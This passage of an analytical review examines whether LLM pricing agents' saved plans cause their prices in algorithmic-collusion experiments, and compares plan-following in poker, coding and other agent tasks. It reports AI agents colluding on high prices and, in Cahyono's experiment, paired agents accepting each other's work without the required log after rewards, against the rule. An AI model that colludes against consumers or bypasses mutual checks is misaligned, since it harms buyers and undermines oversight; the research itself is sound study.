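The sentence about the risk of a price war may also affect the agent's prices by changing what it believes about the market. The instructions attribute the file to "a previous copy of yourself", so an agent that reads about the risk in period 2 may conclude that the earlier copy had evidence for it. The agent would then be cautious because of false information about the market, rather than because it was carrying out a plan.

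### Between the old plan and the price

After reading the implanted plan, the agent still writes a new one before it sets its price. It might copy the warning into the new plan and follow that plan, or it might write about something else and still charge more because it had read the warning. The comparison uses only the prices, so it measures the combined effect of both routes.

It therefore provides little evidence about the plan the agent writes just before setting the price, which is the plan an observer would most naturally compare with that price. To test that plan, the experimenters would have to interrupt the model mid-answer and replace what it had just written.

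The result is also limited because all the new prices come from periods 2 to 13, when agents are still trying out different prices and have little history to go on. A saved plan may matter most at this stage. Fish and colleagues measured the high prices they wanted to explain in periods 251 to 300. By then, each agent sees 100 periods of history and may rely more on what has worked and less on its plan, or it may have formed a habit of following its plan. Implanting the same sentences in late periods would show which is true.

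The results are also less certain than the large samples suggest. Fish and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which treats all the prices as independent observations, but the 3,024 new prices come from only 42 runs. An agent's prices in periods 8 and 9 follow from almost the same history, and each original price serves as the comparison for three new ones.

The test also ignores that each new price has a partner from exactly the same situation. Comparing the prices in pairs would remove the large differences between runs and make the result more certain. The p-values could therefore be too small or too large. The overall changes in opposite directions will probably hold up, but the smaller changes, such as the increase of 0.020 under P1 (p < 0.01), are less certain.

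### How much of the high prices can these plans explain?

Even if we accept the measured effect, plans that mention price wars are too rare to explain much directly. At most 221 of the 25,200 plans contained a sentence about avoiding one. If each of them raised the next price by 0.039, the average price rose by

(221 / 25,200) × 0.039 ≈ 0.0003

Under P2, the average price ended up about 0.22 above the Nash price. The direct effect is several hundred times smaller. Even if every P2 plan had contained such a sentence, the resulting increase of 0.058 would be only about a quarter of the gap.

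The direct effect also can't explain why P1 agents charge more than P2 agents. P1 agents wrote about 60% of the avoidance sentences, but each had only a third of the effect of a P2 agent's sentence. The same calculation gives an increase of about 0.0002 for P1 and 0.0004 for P2, so these sentences would have narrowed the price difference very slightly.

This calculation leaves out any effects on later prices. The regression described earlier gives a rough idea of how much these add. With the P1 coefficients, a one-time increase leads to a total increase, over both firms and all later periods, of

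1 / (1 − 0.484 − 0.103) ≈ 2.4

times the original amount. This would bring the effect on the average price to about 0.0008, which is still tiny.

A regression like this can't detect every lasting effect, though. Two agents in period 5 may be about to start undercutting each other. If one reads a warning about price wars and holds its price, both may find that high prices are profitable, write this down and keep prices high for the next 295 periods. Implantation misses this because it stops after one price. Letting the market continue after the change would show how often it happens.

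Fish and colleagues are aware that there are few such sentences. One of their replies, described above, is that P1 predisposes the agents to "price-war-avoidant" thoughts that they usually don't write down. This may be true, but it changes the claim. If an unwritten inclination keeps prices high, a sentence about price wars is at most an occasional sign of it, and the agents would have set much the same prices without writing the sentence. The sentences also don't seem to be a very good sign of the inclination, since agents with P3 wrote more about price wars but didn't charge more.

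Their other reply, to look at all the plans, is more promising. Each of the 20 clusters contains between 2.5% and 9.1% of the sentences, so the one about undercutting has between 2,200 and about 8,000. That is at least ten times the number about avoiding price wars. If each were in a separate plan and had the measured effect of −0.038, together they would have lowered the average price by between 0.003 and 0.012. This is still small, but it covers only one kind of plan. Nobody has measured the effect of plans that name a price range, which are common and specify much more precisely what to charge.

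### The age of the evidence

Fish and colleagues collected the implantation data in September and October 2024, using the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Their later experiment with GPT-5.2 compared prices and profits. Garra, who had roughly $100 for all his experiments, reproduced the descriptive part of the text analysis with DeepSeek-V3.1. Lee and Park compared what nine newer models wrote with the prices they set, but also did not change the text to see whether the prices changed.

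A newer model might respond differently to an implanted plan than GPT-4 did. GPT-5.2 reasons at length before it answers, so it may work out a price from the market history and largely ignore an old note. Or it may reason more carefully about what the note implies and follow it more closely.

Repeating the two experiments would not be very expensive. Each new price takes one call to the model, and the experiments took 7,056 calls in total. An ordinary run of 300 periods with two agents takes 600 calls, so the two experiments together took about as many calls as 12 ordinary runs. Fish and colleagues did 21 such runs with GPT-5.2.

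## Do newer models' prices follow their written reasoning?

The implantation experiment showed that the content of a saved plan affected the prices GPT-4 set in its early periods. The later experiments below put newer models in similar markets. They compare an agent's written reasoning with its prices, or change things such as the instructions, the market history or the agent's whole memory, but none replaces one plan with another.

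### GPT-5.2's prices

Fish and colleagues found an average price of 1.79 with GPT-5.2 at its "high" reasoning setting, which is about 70% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The median price was 1.72, a little over halfway.

The GPT-5.2 agents earned 27.2 on average, more than the 22.3 at the Nash price but less than the 32.5 that two firms each earn when both charge 1.79. Prices must have varied a lot, either between the two firms or between runs. For example, a firm at 2.10 and a rival at 1.48 also charge 1.79 on average, but their profits average only 23.7. The cheaper firm in such a pair is undercutting its rival heavily, so a high average price doesn't show that agents avoided undercutting.

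Fish and colleagues did not repeat the implantation experiment with GPT-5.2, so their causal evidence covers GPT-4 alone.

### How Lee and Park compare reasoning with prices

Lee and Park tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each 300-period run, they list the influences the agent claims in its reasoning and, separately, those they find in the data.

Another model, Qwen-2.5 32B, reads the reasoning from each period and extracts every claim that one of eight variables affects another. The variables are the agent's price, its competitor's price, each firm's sales, the agent's profit and market share, its long-term strategy, and the risk of a price war. A claim goes on the list if it appears in at least 5 of the 300 periods.

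Lee and Park build the second list mainly with Granger causality. One quantity Granger-causes another if adding its past values improves a forecast based on the other's own past values. For example, if the competitor's recent prices help predict the agent's next price, they record a link from the competitor's price to the agent's. They add the links found by PCMCI+, an algorithm that can also detect links within a single period.

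They then compare the lists, using only the agent's price, its competitor's price, the agent's sales and its profit. These four variables form six pairs. Let J be the number of pairs on both lists divided by the number on at least one list, and let φ be the share of the common pairs for which the lists also agree on the direction of influence. The score for structural faithfulness is

C = (3J + 2φ + 1) / 6

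Suppose an agent claims that its competitor's price affects its own price and that its own price affects its sales. The data confirm the first link, don't show the second, and contain a third link that the agent never mentioned. Then J = 1/3 and φ = 1, so C is 0.67. An agent can therefore get a fairly high score when only one link in three matches. (Lee and Park say that they stretch the scale so that it starts at zero, but the averages they print for six of the nine models fit the formula above, and the other three are about 0.03 lower.)

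They also measure intent faithfulness, or whether an agent's prices are as competitive or cooperative as its written reasoning. They use keywords to classify the reasoning from each period as competitive, cooperative or neutral. A price is competitive if it is clearly below the competitor's previous price, cooperative if it is clearly above it, and neutral otherwise. They then compare how often each category occurs in the text and in the prices using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the text and prices have no categories in common. For example, if the text is cooperative half the time and neutral half the time, while the prices are always neutral, the divergence is 0.31.

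### What the nine models did

Lee and Park measure collusion by profit, on a scale where 0 should mean the Nash profit and 1 the monopoly profit. They give these profits as 0.183 and 0.316 per potential customer, but the formulas for this market give 0.223 and 0.337. They seem to have calculated the scores with the lower values. Two firms at the monopoly price would then score about 1.16, and the highest score in any period of their data is 1.161. Two firms at the Nash price would score about 0.30 instead of 0. The third column of this table corrects for this.

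| Model | Profit score as printed | Corrected profit score | Match between claimed and measured influences (C) | Gap between stated and actual intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.678 | 0.096 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.3 | 0.937 | 0.232 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.1 | 0.861 | 0.029 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | −0.1 | 0.892 | 0.226 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.7 | 0.856 | 0.333 |
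| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −1.3 | 0.773 | 0.463 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | −1.4 | 0.681 | 0.334 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −1.7 | 0.699 | 0.411 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −2.9 | 0.672 | 0.352 |

The correction doesn't change the order of the models, but only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 remain clearly above the Nash profit. Most of the small open models earn much less than that, and Llama often sells below cost. One possible reason is that the instructions Lee and Park print don't mention the cost.

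GPT-5 best illustrates the title *Faithful yet Collusive*. Its reasoning matches the measured influences better than any other model's, and it still earns more than the Nash profit. These findings are compatible because an agent could write that it considers its competitor's price, do so, and keep its own price high as a result. Sonnet 4.5 has the highest profits and one of the lowest scores for structural faithfulness, but the gap between its stated and actual intent is small. Across the nine models, profits and structural faithfulness show no clear relationship (rank correlation of −0.30, p = 0.43), although nine models are too few to rule one out.

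Lee and Park also found no clear pattern with three firms. They checked whether each agent's reasoning mentioned the other firms, and whether each firm's past prices helped predict the others' prices. In five of six GPT-5 runs, they found all six possible links between firms in the price data, and GPT-5's reasoning included all six in every run. The scores they derive from this are hard to interpret, because by their definition five perfect matches in six runs should give an average of at least 0.83, but they report 0.594.

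### What these scores leave out

The structural faithfulness scores don't measure whether concern about price wars affects prices. Price-war risk is one of the eight variables in the list of claims, but Lee and Park leave it out of the final comparison because there is no series of numbers to compare it with. How often an agent mentions price wars therefore doesn't directly affect its score.

Three of the six pairs in the score don't include the agent's price. The demand formula makes the competitor's price affect the agent's sales, and sales affect profit, regardless of what the agent is thinking. An agent gets credit for describing these links correctly, but this only shows that it understands the market, not how it chooses a price.

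The method also works badly when prices are stable. In one three-firm run, Sonnet 4.5 agents reached a price near the monopoly level within 20 periods and barely changed it afterwards, which left little variation for a Granger causality test to use. In a similar run, GPT-5 agents went through a price war midway and then recovered, so their prices varied much more. Sonnet's lower score may therefore be partly due to its steadier prices. This is a serious problem for studying price wars, because the prices of an agent that successfully avoids one may hardly change.

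The measure of intent has a different weakness. It compares totals over the whole run rather than the text and price of each period, so an agent that wrote cooperatively in the first 150 periods and priced cooperatively only in the last 150 could have a gap of zero. It also counts two agents that both hold their prices at 1.92 as neutral, although economists would regard this as the clearest case of cooperation.

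Lee and Park varied the number of firms and the instructions. When they added to the instructions that a lower price may increase sales, Haiku's printed profit score fell from 0.72 to 0.02 and GPT-5's from 0.66 to 0.46. But the instructions could change the reasoning and the price separately, as with P1 and P2, so these results are evidence that the prices are consistent with the reasoning, but not that the reasoning caused them.

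### The same reason for different prices

In the experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), reasoning that mentions price wars often appears next to a specific price. The experiments mainly used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model trained to reason before it answers. As in the GPT-4 experiments, each agent is shown the plan it wrote in the previous period. Its instructions also include a discount factor, which is how much the next period's profit is worth compared with this period's. When both agents had a factor of 0.95, prices averaged 1.80 over ten runs.

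One of these agents charged $1.79, slightly below its opponent's price, and gave "avoiding a potential price war" as a reason. Other agents gave much the same reason for different prices. One charged $1.65 against an opponent at about $1.60. Another charged $1.90 early in a run and later charged $1.75 against an opponent at $1.80, mentioning price wars both times. We cannot predict an agent's price, or even whether it will charge more or less than its opponent, just from knowing that it wants to avoid a price war.

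The concern could still have affected how far the agents undercut their rivals. Against a rival at 1.80, the most profitable price for a single period is about 1.61, so the agent that charged 1.75 gave up some immediate profit. It might have done this to avoid retaliation, or out of caution, since it didn't know the demand formula and couldn't calculate the most profitable price.

In the run with the five-cent undercut, the agent competed against a smaller model and mentioned avoiding price wars 97 times in the first 344 periods. It changed its price 48 times, compared with 83 for the smaller model, and charged less on average (1.82 against 1.89). Concern about price wars may therefore be associated with steady prices more than with especially high ones, though this is only one run.

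On the response form, the agents also give the price first, then a rationale, and then a plan, so the rationale cannot have caused the price. The model reasons before it fills in the form, and the same consideration may have come up then, but the rationale alone is no evidence that it did. Keppo and colleagues describe such quotes as suggestive and say that their experiments do not identify how the agents come to collude.

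The clearest causal result in these experiments comes from changing the instructions. When both agents had a discount factor of 0, meaning future profit was worth nothing, prices averaged 1.47, the Nash price. The contrast was even larger with GPT-5-mini, where prices averaged 2.31 for patient agents and 1.05 for impatient ones, with five runs per condition. With GPT-4 under P3, by contrast, a vague statement that earlier profit is better left prices almost unchanged.

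The discount factor may be another cause of both the high prices and the writing about price wars. Losing future profit is a reason to avoid a price war only if the agent values future profit, which could explain why patient agents write about price wars.

### What the agent sees of the past

An agent that keeps notes may still set very different prices depending on how it sees the market history. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market where the cheapest firm gets every customer. This makes undercutting extremely profitable, and the Nash price is close to the unit cost.

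Some agents in this market saw the full record of past prices, including their rival's, and set one price in every period. When they competed against each other, they could keep prices well above cost. Other agents saw only a summary of how profitable their own prices had been. Every 25 periods, they assigned a probability to each possible price, and the market drew their prices from these probabilities. When two of these agents competed, prices moved towards the competitive level.

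The agents with the summary also received their own earlier plans and insights, so saved notes are not enough to keep prices high. Bichler and colleagues add that agents often recognised high prices as profitable, but coordinated on them more reliably in some set-ups than in others. So an agent can apparently write that high prices would be profitable and still end up charging low ones.

The form of the history may not be the only cause of the difference, because these two kinds of agents also differed in how often they decided and in whether they chose a price or a set of probabilities. Still, the full record makes a long run of high prices easy to see and continue without notes, as in the earlier example of forty periods at 1.80.

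Bichler and colleagues also wrote a simple program that imitates how the agents with summaries change their prices. It mostly keeps its previous probabilities of choosing each price, puts more weight on prices that have recently been profitable, and tries only a few higher prices. They found that this could explain both the fall in prices between two such agents and their profitable undercutting of slower learning algorithms. Because the program doesn't use written reasoning, it shows that pricing like this can happen without a plan, but the language model might still use its notes to arrive at the same behaviour.

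### Replacing an agent together with its notes

Replacing an agent is the most drastic way to remove its notes. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, did this in a small pilot with GPT-6-Luna, using P1 and the same kind of notes files as Fish and colleagues. Five markets ran for 30 periods each. Cahyono then continued each market three times for 10 more periods, once with both agents kept, once with one replaced by a fresh agent, and once with both replaced.

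He counted a period as collusive if both prices were between about 1.70 and 2.32. The lower limit is halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices, and the upper limit is 20% above the monopoly price. Three of the five markets reached this band in at least two periods, while prices in the other two stayed above the monopoly price. Across the three collusive markets, both firms priced within the band in:

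- 30 of 30 periods when both agents stayed;
- 9 of 30 periods when a fresh agent replaced one of them;
- 1 of 30 periods when fresh agents replaced both.

Prices rose without the notes. Fresh agents started near the maximum price that the instructions mention, which is above the band. If the old agents' notes did affect prices, they may have helped to keep prices down at a more profitable level. That would be useful information about the market, but unrelated to avoiding price wars.

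The pilot can't show whether the notes had even this effect, because a fresh agent lacks everything its predecessor had learned and Cahyono did not include a condition that removed only the notes. Replacing one agent also reveals little about the agent that stayed. A period counts only if both prices are in the band, so the newcomer could end the collusion even if the other agent continued as before. Cahyono concluded that the pilot gave no usable test, because fresh agents did not start from competitive prices.

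Cahyono's main experiment, which is not about pricing, does separate the parts of an agent's memory. Two agents check each other's work, and the rules allow them to accept it only after seeing a complete log. The log is too long to send, but rewards encourage the agents to accept anyway. Once a pair had begun accepting work without the log, Cahyono stopped the rewards and deleted various parts of both agents' memories.

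| What the agents remembered | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Everything except their private reflections | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Everything except their past messages to each other | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures show how often both agents still accepted each other's work against the rule. The private reflections are the closest equivalent to a pricing agent's notes, since each agent writes them for itself and rereads them later. Deleting them made little difference, but deleting the messages stopped the behaviour completely in GPT-6-Luna. DeepSeek agents continued after losing either one, presumably because the rest of their memory contained enough of the same information. GPT-4 was similar in the single-firm market, where either saved file could largely make up for losing the other.

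## Do agents carry out stated plans in other tasks?

It is hard to check whether a pricing agent has followed a plan to avoid a price war, because so many prices are compatible with it. It is easier to check whether a poker agent raises after announcing a raise, or whether a programming agent tests its fix after saying it will. Researchers have compared agents' actions with decisions they announce, plans they receive, plans they write for themselves and general promises, all of which have something in common with a pricing agent's plan.

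### Announced decisions

Agents' actions matched their words most closely in poker. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had language models play Texas Hold'em against copies of themselves. Some agents had to reason about their hand, write their decision (fold, check, call or raise) on its own line, and then enter an action in a machine-readable form. The action contradicted the written decision in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. These figures exclude responses without a readable decision line, which made up 38% of DeepSeek-Reasoner's responses.

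Wang also measured the mismatch with a cruder method and got 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. A program searched each agent's reasoning for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" and took the last one as the decision. This can produce false contradictions. If an agent writes, "I should raise. With a weaker hand, it would be best to call," and then raises, the program counts a contradiction because the last phrase was about calling. The program also found no usable phrase in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Flash-Lite's. The method barely worked on DeepSeek-Reasoner because that model returns its reasoning separately from its answer.

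Anyone who compares pricing plans with prices could make the same mistake. An agent that writes "we could undercut, but this might start a price war" mentions undercutting but doesn't plan to do it. A keyword search, like the one Lee and Park used to sort reasoning into competitive and cooperative, can easily misclassify this as a plan to undercut.

The low mismatch rates in poker apply to statements that name the action shortly before the agent takes it. The pricing equivalent is a new plan to "charge $1.80" followed by a price of $1.80, which a model can get right just by copying. The rates also don't show that the statement causes the action, because Wang did not alter the decision line to see whether the action changed.

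### From reasons to a decision

"Avoid a price war" doesn't name a price, so the agent still has to work out what to charge. Wang tested a similar step by making Haiku show its working. Before each action, it wrote down its equity (its estimated chance of winning the hand), the pot odds, a rule and its decision. The pot odds are

pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it exceeded them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

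In one case, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, the odds when a player must put in 10 chips to call for a pot of 50. Its equity was nearly twice the rule's threshold for raising, 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217, so it should have raised. It called instead, citing the hand's "marginal strength against multiple opponents".

Haiku's decision differed from a reference action, based on simulated equity, in 731 of 1,928 cases. Of the 653 errors Wang could interpret, about 38% came from a poor estimate of the equity and 29% were close calls. In the remaining 33%, as in the example, Haiku had plausible numbers and the right rule, but its decision didn't follow from them. In all but one of these 218 cases, Haiku was too cautious and called, checked or folded when the rule required a raise.

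Wang argues that bad arithmetic would have produced errors in both directions. But the rule is much easier to break by being too cautious than by being too reckless. When there is no bet to call, the pot odds are 0, so the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning. An agent can only break the rule there by being too cautious, and a sensible poker player often would break it. The rule was also Haiku's own only in the sense that Haiku copied it from the prompt. Haiku may have trusted its judgement of the hand more than the rule.

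When Wang told Haiku to apply the rule mechanically and to raise "even with a weak-looking hand", misapplications fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in 3.1% of decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku in the original run.

A pricing agent could similarly give a sensible reason, pick a price that doesn't follow from it, and then charge that price. Comparing the announced price with the actual one would not reveal the mismatch between the reason and the price. It is less clear which way a cautious pricing agent would err, because holding a high price risks losing customers and cutting it risks a price war.

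### Plans that someone else wrote

In the implantation experiment, GPT-4 received a plan from another run. Developers do something similar when they put a plan in a programming agent's instructions. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) examines 21,120 attempts by such agents to fix bugs in real software. The agents ran on GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small. The standard plan has four phases: read the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and test the patch.

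They score how well an agent follows the plan on three measures:

- **Coverage** is the share of planned phases that the agent carries out at least once.
- **Order** is the largest number of phases whose first appearances are in the planned order, divided by the number of planned phases.
- **Fidelity** is the number of planned phases divided by that number plus the number of unplanned kinds of activity.

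The overall score is the cube root of the product of all three. These are the scores for some typical cases:

| What the agent does | Coverage | Order | Fidelity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the plan exactly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Follows the plan and also runs the software's existing tests | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.93 |
| Reproduces the bug before reading the code | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Reads the code and patches it, without any tests | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.63 |

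An agent that skips half the plan still scores 0.63, so a fairly high score doesn't rule out a serious departure from the plan. A low score can also result from sensible choices, such as running the existing tests. GPT-5 mini often skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems, where it could find the fault without doing so.

When Liu and colleagues removed the plan, Devstral-small still mostly went through the same phases in order, and GPT-5 mini went through most of them. Their earlier compliance was therefore weak evidence that they were following instructions, just as holding a price at 1.80 is weak evidence that a pricing agent is following its plan if it would have held that price anyway. The DeepSeek models changed much more, and mostly read the code and patched it straight away. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the plan, and the drop was particularly large for DeepSeek-R1,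 even though it had followed the plan least closely.

Changing the plan had mixed effects. When the plan put patching the code before reproducing the bug, DeepSeek-V3 often followed it, but Devstral-small usually kept to the old order. Devstral-small's order score was about 0.75, as we would expect if one of the four phases was out of place. When the plan left out reproducing the bug, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced it less consistently than they had with no plan, so the plan had some effect even on these models.

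In 349 cases, DeepSeek-R1 responded to the same omission by producing malformed commands until the attempt ended. Its behaviour clearly depended on the text of the plan, but nothing in the shorter plan called for malformed commands. Implanted pricing plans could also have side effects like this, so the direction of a price change matters as well as its size.

When Liu and colleagues reminded the agent of the standard plan every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs. Only DeepSeek-V3's compliance score rose noticeably, so the reminders may have affected details that the score doesn't capture, such as how much time an agent spent on irrelevant files. A pricing agent gets such a reminder every period, but it also rewrites the plan each time, which these programming agents didn't do.

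### Plans that agents wrote themselves

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* covers agents that write their own plans, as pricing agents do. For each task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B or Gemma-4-26B chose a type of plan, such as a fixed list of steps or a set of subgoals, and wrote the plan. The model then acted one step at a time with the plan in view. A program checked whether the actions included every step of the plan in order, allowing extra actions in between. The table shows how often the actions met this test.

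| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated household tasks (ALFWorld) | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Recorded websites (Mind2Web) | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| Working websites (WebArena) | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |
| Software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |

Between 32% and 88% of attempts departed from the plan, compared with about 1% of announced poker decisions. Much of this difference arises because a poker agent has to carry out only one decision, whereas these agents had to complete every step. An agent that carried out each step 90% of the time would complete only 59% of five-step plans and 35% of ten-step plans.

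This can't explain the whole decline with length. On household tasks, Gemma kept to 49.6% of plans with four or five steps, which implies about 86% reliability per step. At that rate, it would have kept to roughly 36% of plans with six or seven steps, but it kept to only 4.8%. Longer plans may belong to harder tasks, or the agents may have lost track of the longer plans.

An agent may also miss a step without abandoning its plan. Agents wrote their plans before exploring, so a step such as taking a mug from the countertop could prove impossible. They were also limited to 24 actions, and an agent that ran out would presumably count as departing from its plan. Two annotators who read the same 100 household attempts found them hard to judge too, agreeing on 71% of them (a kappa of 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The program agreed with each annotator about as well as they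 agreed with each other.

Writing a plan made little difference to success on household tasks. DeepSeek succeeded in 48% of them with a plan and 44% without one, and Qwen in about 54% either way. When a program forced these two models to carry out a fixed plan without revising it, their success rates were only modestly higher, at 56% and 55%. Gemma gained far more, rising from 15% to 52%. A method that lets the model try several plans from a fresh start brought DeepSeek to 92%, but some of that gain came from the extra attempts. For DeepSeek and Qwen, ignoring a fixed plan doesn't seem to have reduced success much.

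A pricing agent has less opportunity to drift, because it takes only one action before it writes a new plan. But it can abandon a long-term plan even if its price matches its latest plan in every period. For example, it might plan in period 9 to hold its price for five periods, then in period 10 write a new plan to undercut and do so. To find out whether an agent sticks to its plan to avoid price wars, we would have to compare its prices with older plans too.

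### Promises under pressure

"Avoid a price war" is also a bit like a promise about how to behave when a situation becomes difficult. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, tested such promises in a simulated workplace. Their agents were GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and each of the 5,760 runs had three turns:

1. The agent says how it would handle a conflict between company policy and pressure to ignore it.
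2. It chooses from several options in a specific situation, often with pressure to break a rule.
3. It faces an objection to its choice and decides again.

Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the commitment in each agent's first answer from 1 to 5 and checked whether the final choice followed the rules. Every agent scored at least 4 in every run. In the main condition, GLM broke the rules in its final choice in 6.2% of runs, DeepSeek in 5.5% and Gemma in 2.9%.

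Kang and colleagues point out that because every agent made a strong promise, these are simply the rates at which the agents broke the rules. The promise doesn't help predict which agent will break them, or when. It might still have made the agents more obedient, since it stayed in the conversation while they chose. Testing this would require comparable runs without the opening question, which the experiment didn't include.

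The experiment did vary whether agents saw two other texts, a description of their principles and a short memory of times they had resisted pressure. Agents in the main condition read both. Removing them lowered Gemma's compliance from 97.1% to 91.2% but had no clear effect on GLM or DeepSeek. All three models still promised to follow the rules, so the texts affected Gemma's choices without visibly changing its commitment. Pricing agents' insights could likewise matter more for some models than for others.

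If a pricing agent broke its plan 3% of the time, it would do so about nine times in 300 periods, and a single deep cut might be enough to start a price war. The comparison with other tasks is loose because the agents in those tasks were usually under pressure from someone who wanted them to break a rule. The closest equivalent in a pricing market is a rival that keeps undercutting, and there the agent also has a financial reason to respond.

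### Predictions about their own behaviour

A regulator could also ask a pricing agent how it would respond to a price cut. The answer would be a prediction, which differs from a plan because the agent doesn't normally see its answer again when it acts.

Early results were poor. *Automated Social Science* (Manning, Zhu and Horton, 2024) used a language model both to design social experiments and to play the people in them. The researchers then asked the model to predict the size of each factor's effect on the outcome, and its predictions were on average 13.2 times as large as the effects in the simulations.

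Later work suggested that models might have special knowledge of themselves. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and that they did so better than other models trained on the same task. Other researchers replied that a model is good at predicting any model similar to it, and is most similar to itself. In a test closer to the pricing question, Laine and colleagues asked models to predict which of two equally applicable rules they would use. All the models did only slightly better than chance.

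Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made the broadest comparison, with nine sets of behavioural tests and 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. For example, they asked each model how often it would abandon a correct answer on various subjects when a user objected. They then correlated the predictions with its actual behaviour, where 1 would mean a perfect match in pattern and 0 no relationship:

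| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, shown the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general and shown the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, shown the questions | 0.35 |

The models' predictions therefore seem to reflect some information about how AI systems behave in general, but little about how they differ from one another. The models also predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger models predicted their own behaviour no more accurately than smaller ones did.

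Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found a similarly weak correlation of 0.09 between models' self-descriptions and people's ratings of the models' behaviour. Better-matched questions may not be enough to fix this, since *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) reports that models' answers predicted their behaviour poorly even when the test situations closely matched the statements they had agreed or disagreed with.

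Models' behavior matches their stated intentions more closely when they can still see what they said. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models about their intentions and attitudes in a specific task, then gave them the task. Across tests of risk-taking, honesty and giving in to social pressure, the correlation between the models' answers and their behavior averaged 0.40 when both were in the same conversation. In separate conversations, the correlation collapsed for giving in to social pressure but partly remained for honesty.

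A saved pricing plan is more like the first arrangement, so it is more likely to match the price than an answer to a regulator's question would be. But even within one conversation, the correlation between answers and actions varied widely between models. It averaged 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do the opposite of what its answers suggested.

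## Why might a plan and a later action come apart?

Suppose two firms have both been charging 1.80. One firm's agent plans to hold that price to avoid a price war, but charges 1.70 in the next period. Some explanations for the cut would be a reason to distrust the agent's plans, but others would not. The cut may even have been the right response to something the rival did. The explanations also predict different price patterns, so we can sometimes tell them apart.

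### The plan was too vague

If the agent planned only to "avoid drastic drops", a cut from 1.80 to 1.70 may not break its plan. Suppose two agents share this plan, start at 1.92, and each lower their price by 2 cents per period. They reach the Nash price after 23 periods, and each firm's profit falls from 33.7 to 22.3 per period, although neither agent made a drastic cut. Lee's DeepSeek agents reached low prices in similarly small steps.

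If agents depart from their plans because the plans are vague, they should follow plans that name a price much more closely than plans that give only general advice. The poker results fit this prediction, although those agents announced each move just before making it, which could also explain the close match. The GPT-4 agents wrote both kinds of plan, so their existing records would be enough to test the prediction for pricing.

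### Something changed

The rival may have cut its price to 1.70 after the agent wrote its plan. Holding at the planned 1.80 would then earn the agent 27.2 per period, while matching the cut would earn it 30.4. Matching also shows the rival that undercutting won't stay profitable for long. An agent that really does aim to avoid price wars could therefore have good reasons to abandon its planned price, and counting this as a failure would be odd.

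Departures of this kind should follow a change in the market history. In the main experiment, the sales formula has no random element, so sales and profits repeat exactly while both prices stay the same. An agent that suddenly cuts its price after a long flat stretch has learned nothing new, except perhaps that its rival is steady. (Fish and colleagues also ran markets with random noise, where unexpected sales figures could prompt a change even at constant prices.)

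A cut by the rival doesn't justify every response, though. If the rival goes from 1.80 to 1.78 and the agent drops its price to 1.50, the rival's cut explains why the agent changed its price when it did, but not why it went so low.

### The history or the instructions outweighed the plan

A model may simply continue the pattern in its market history, whatever the plan recommends.

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) used a simple game to show that language models can favor actions they have often taken before. The model repeatedly chooses one of ten buttons, each with its own average reward, and sees its past choices and rewards. The researchers filled this record with up to 100 repetitions of one button and checked which button the model chose next. With many repetitions, the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 chose the repeated button 96%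 of the time, even when its average reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter version did so only 14% of the time, so this may be less of a problem for the larger models used in most pricing experiments.

A pricing agent with this bias would carry out plans to hold its price more reliably than plans to change it. In the earlier example of forty periods at 1.80, it would seem to be following its plan. After forty periods at 1.50, it would stay at 1.50 even if it planned to raise its price and end the price war. Looking only at agents that hold high prices would hide this failure.

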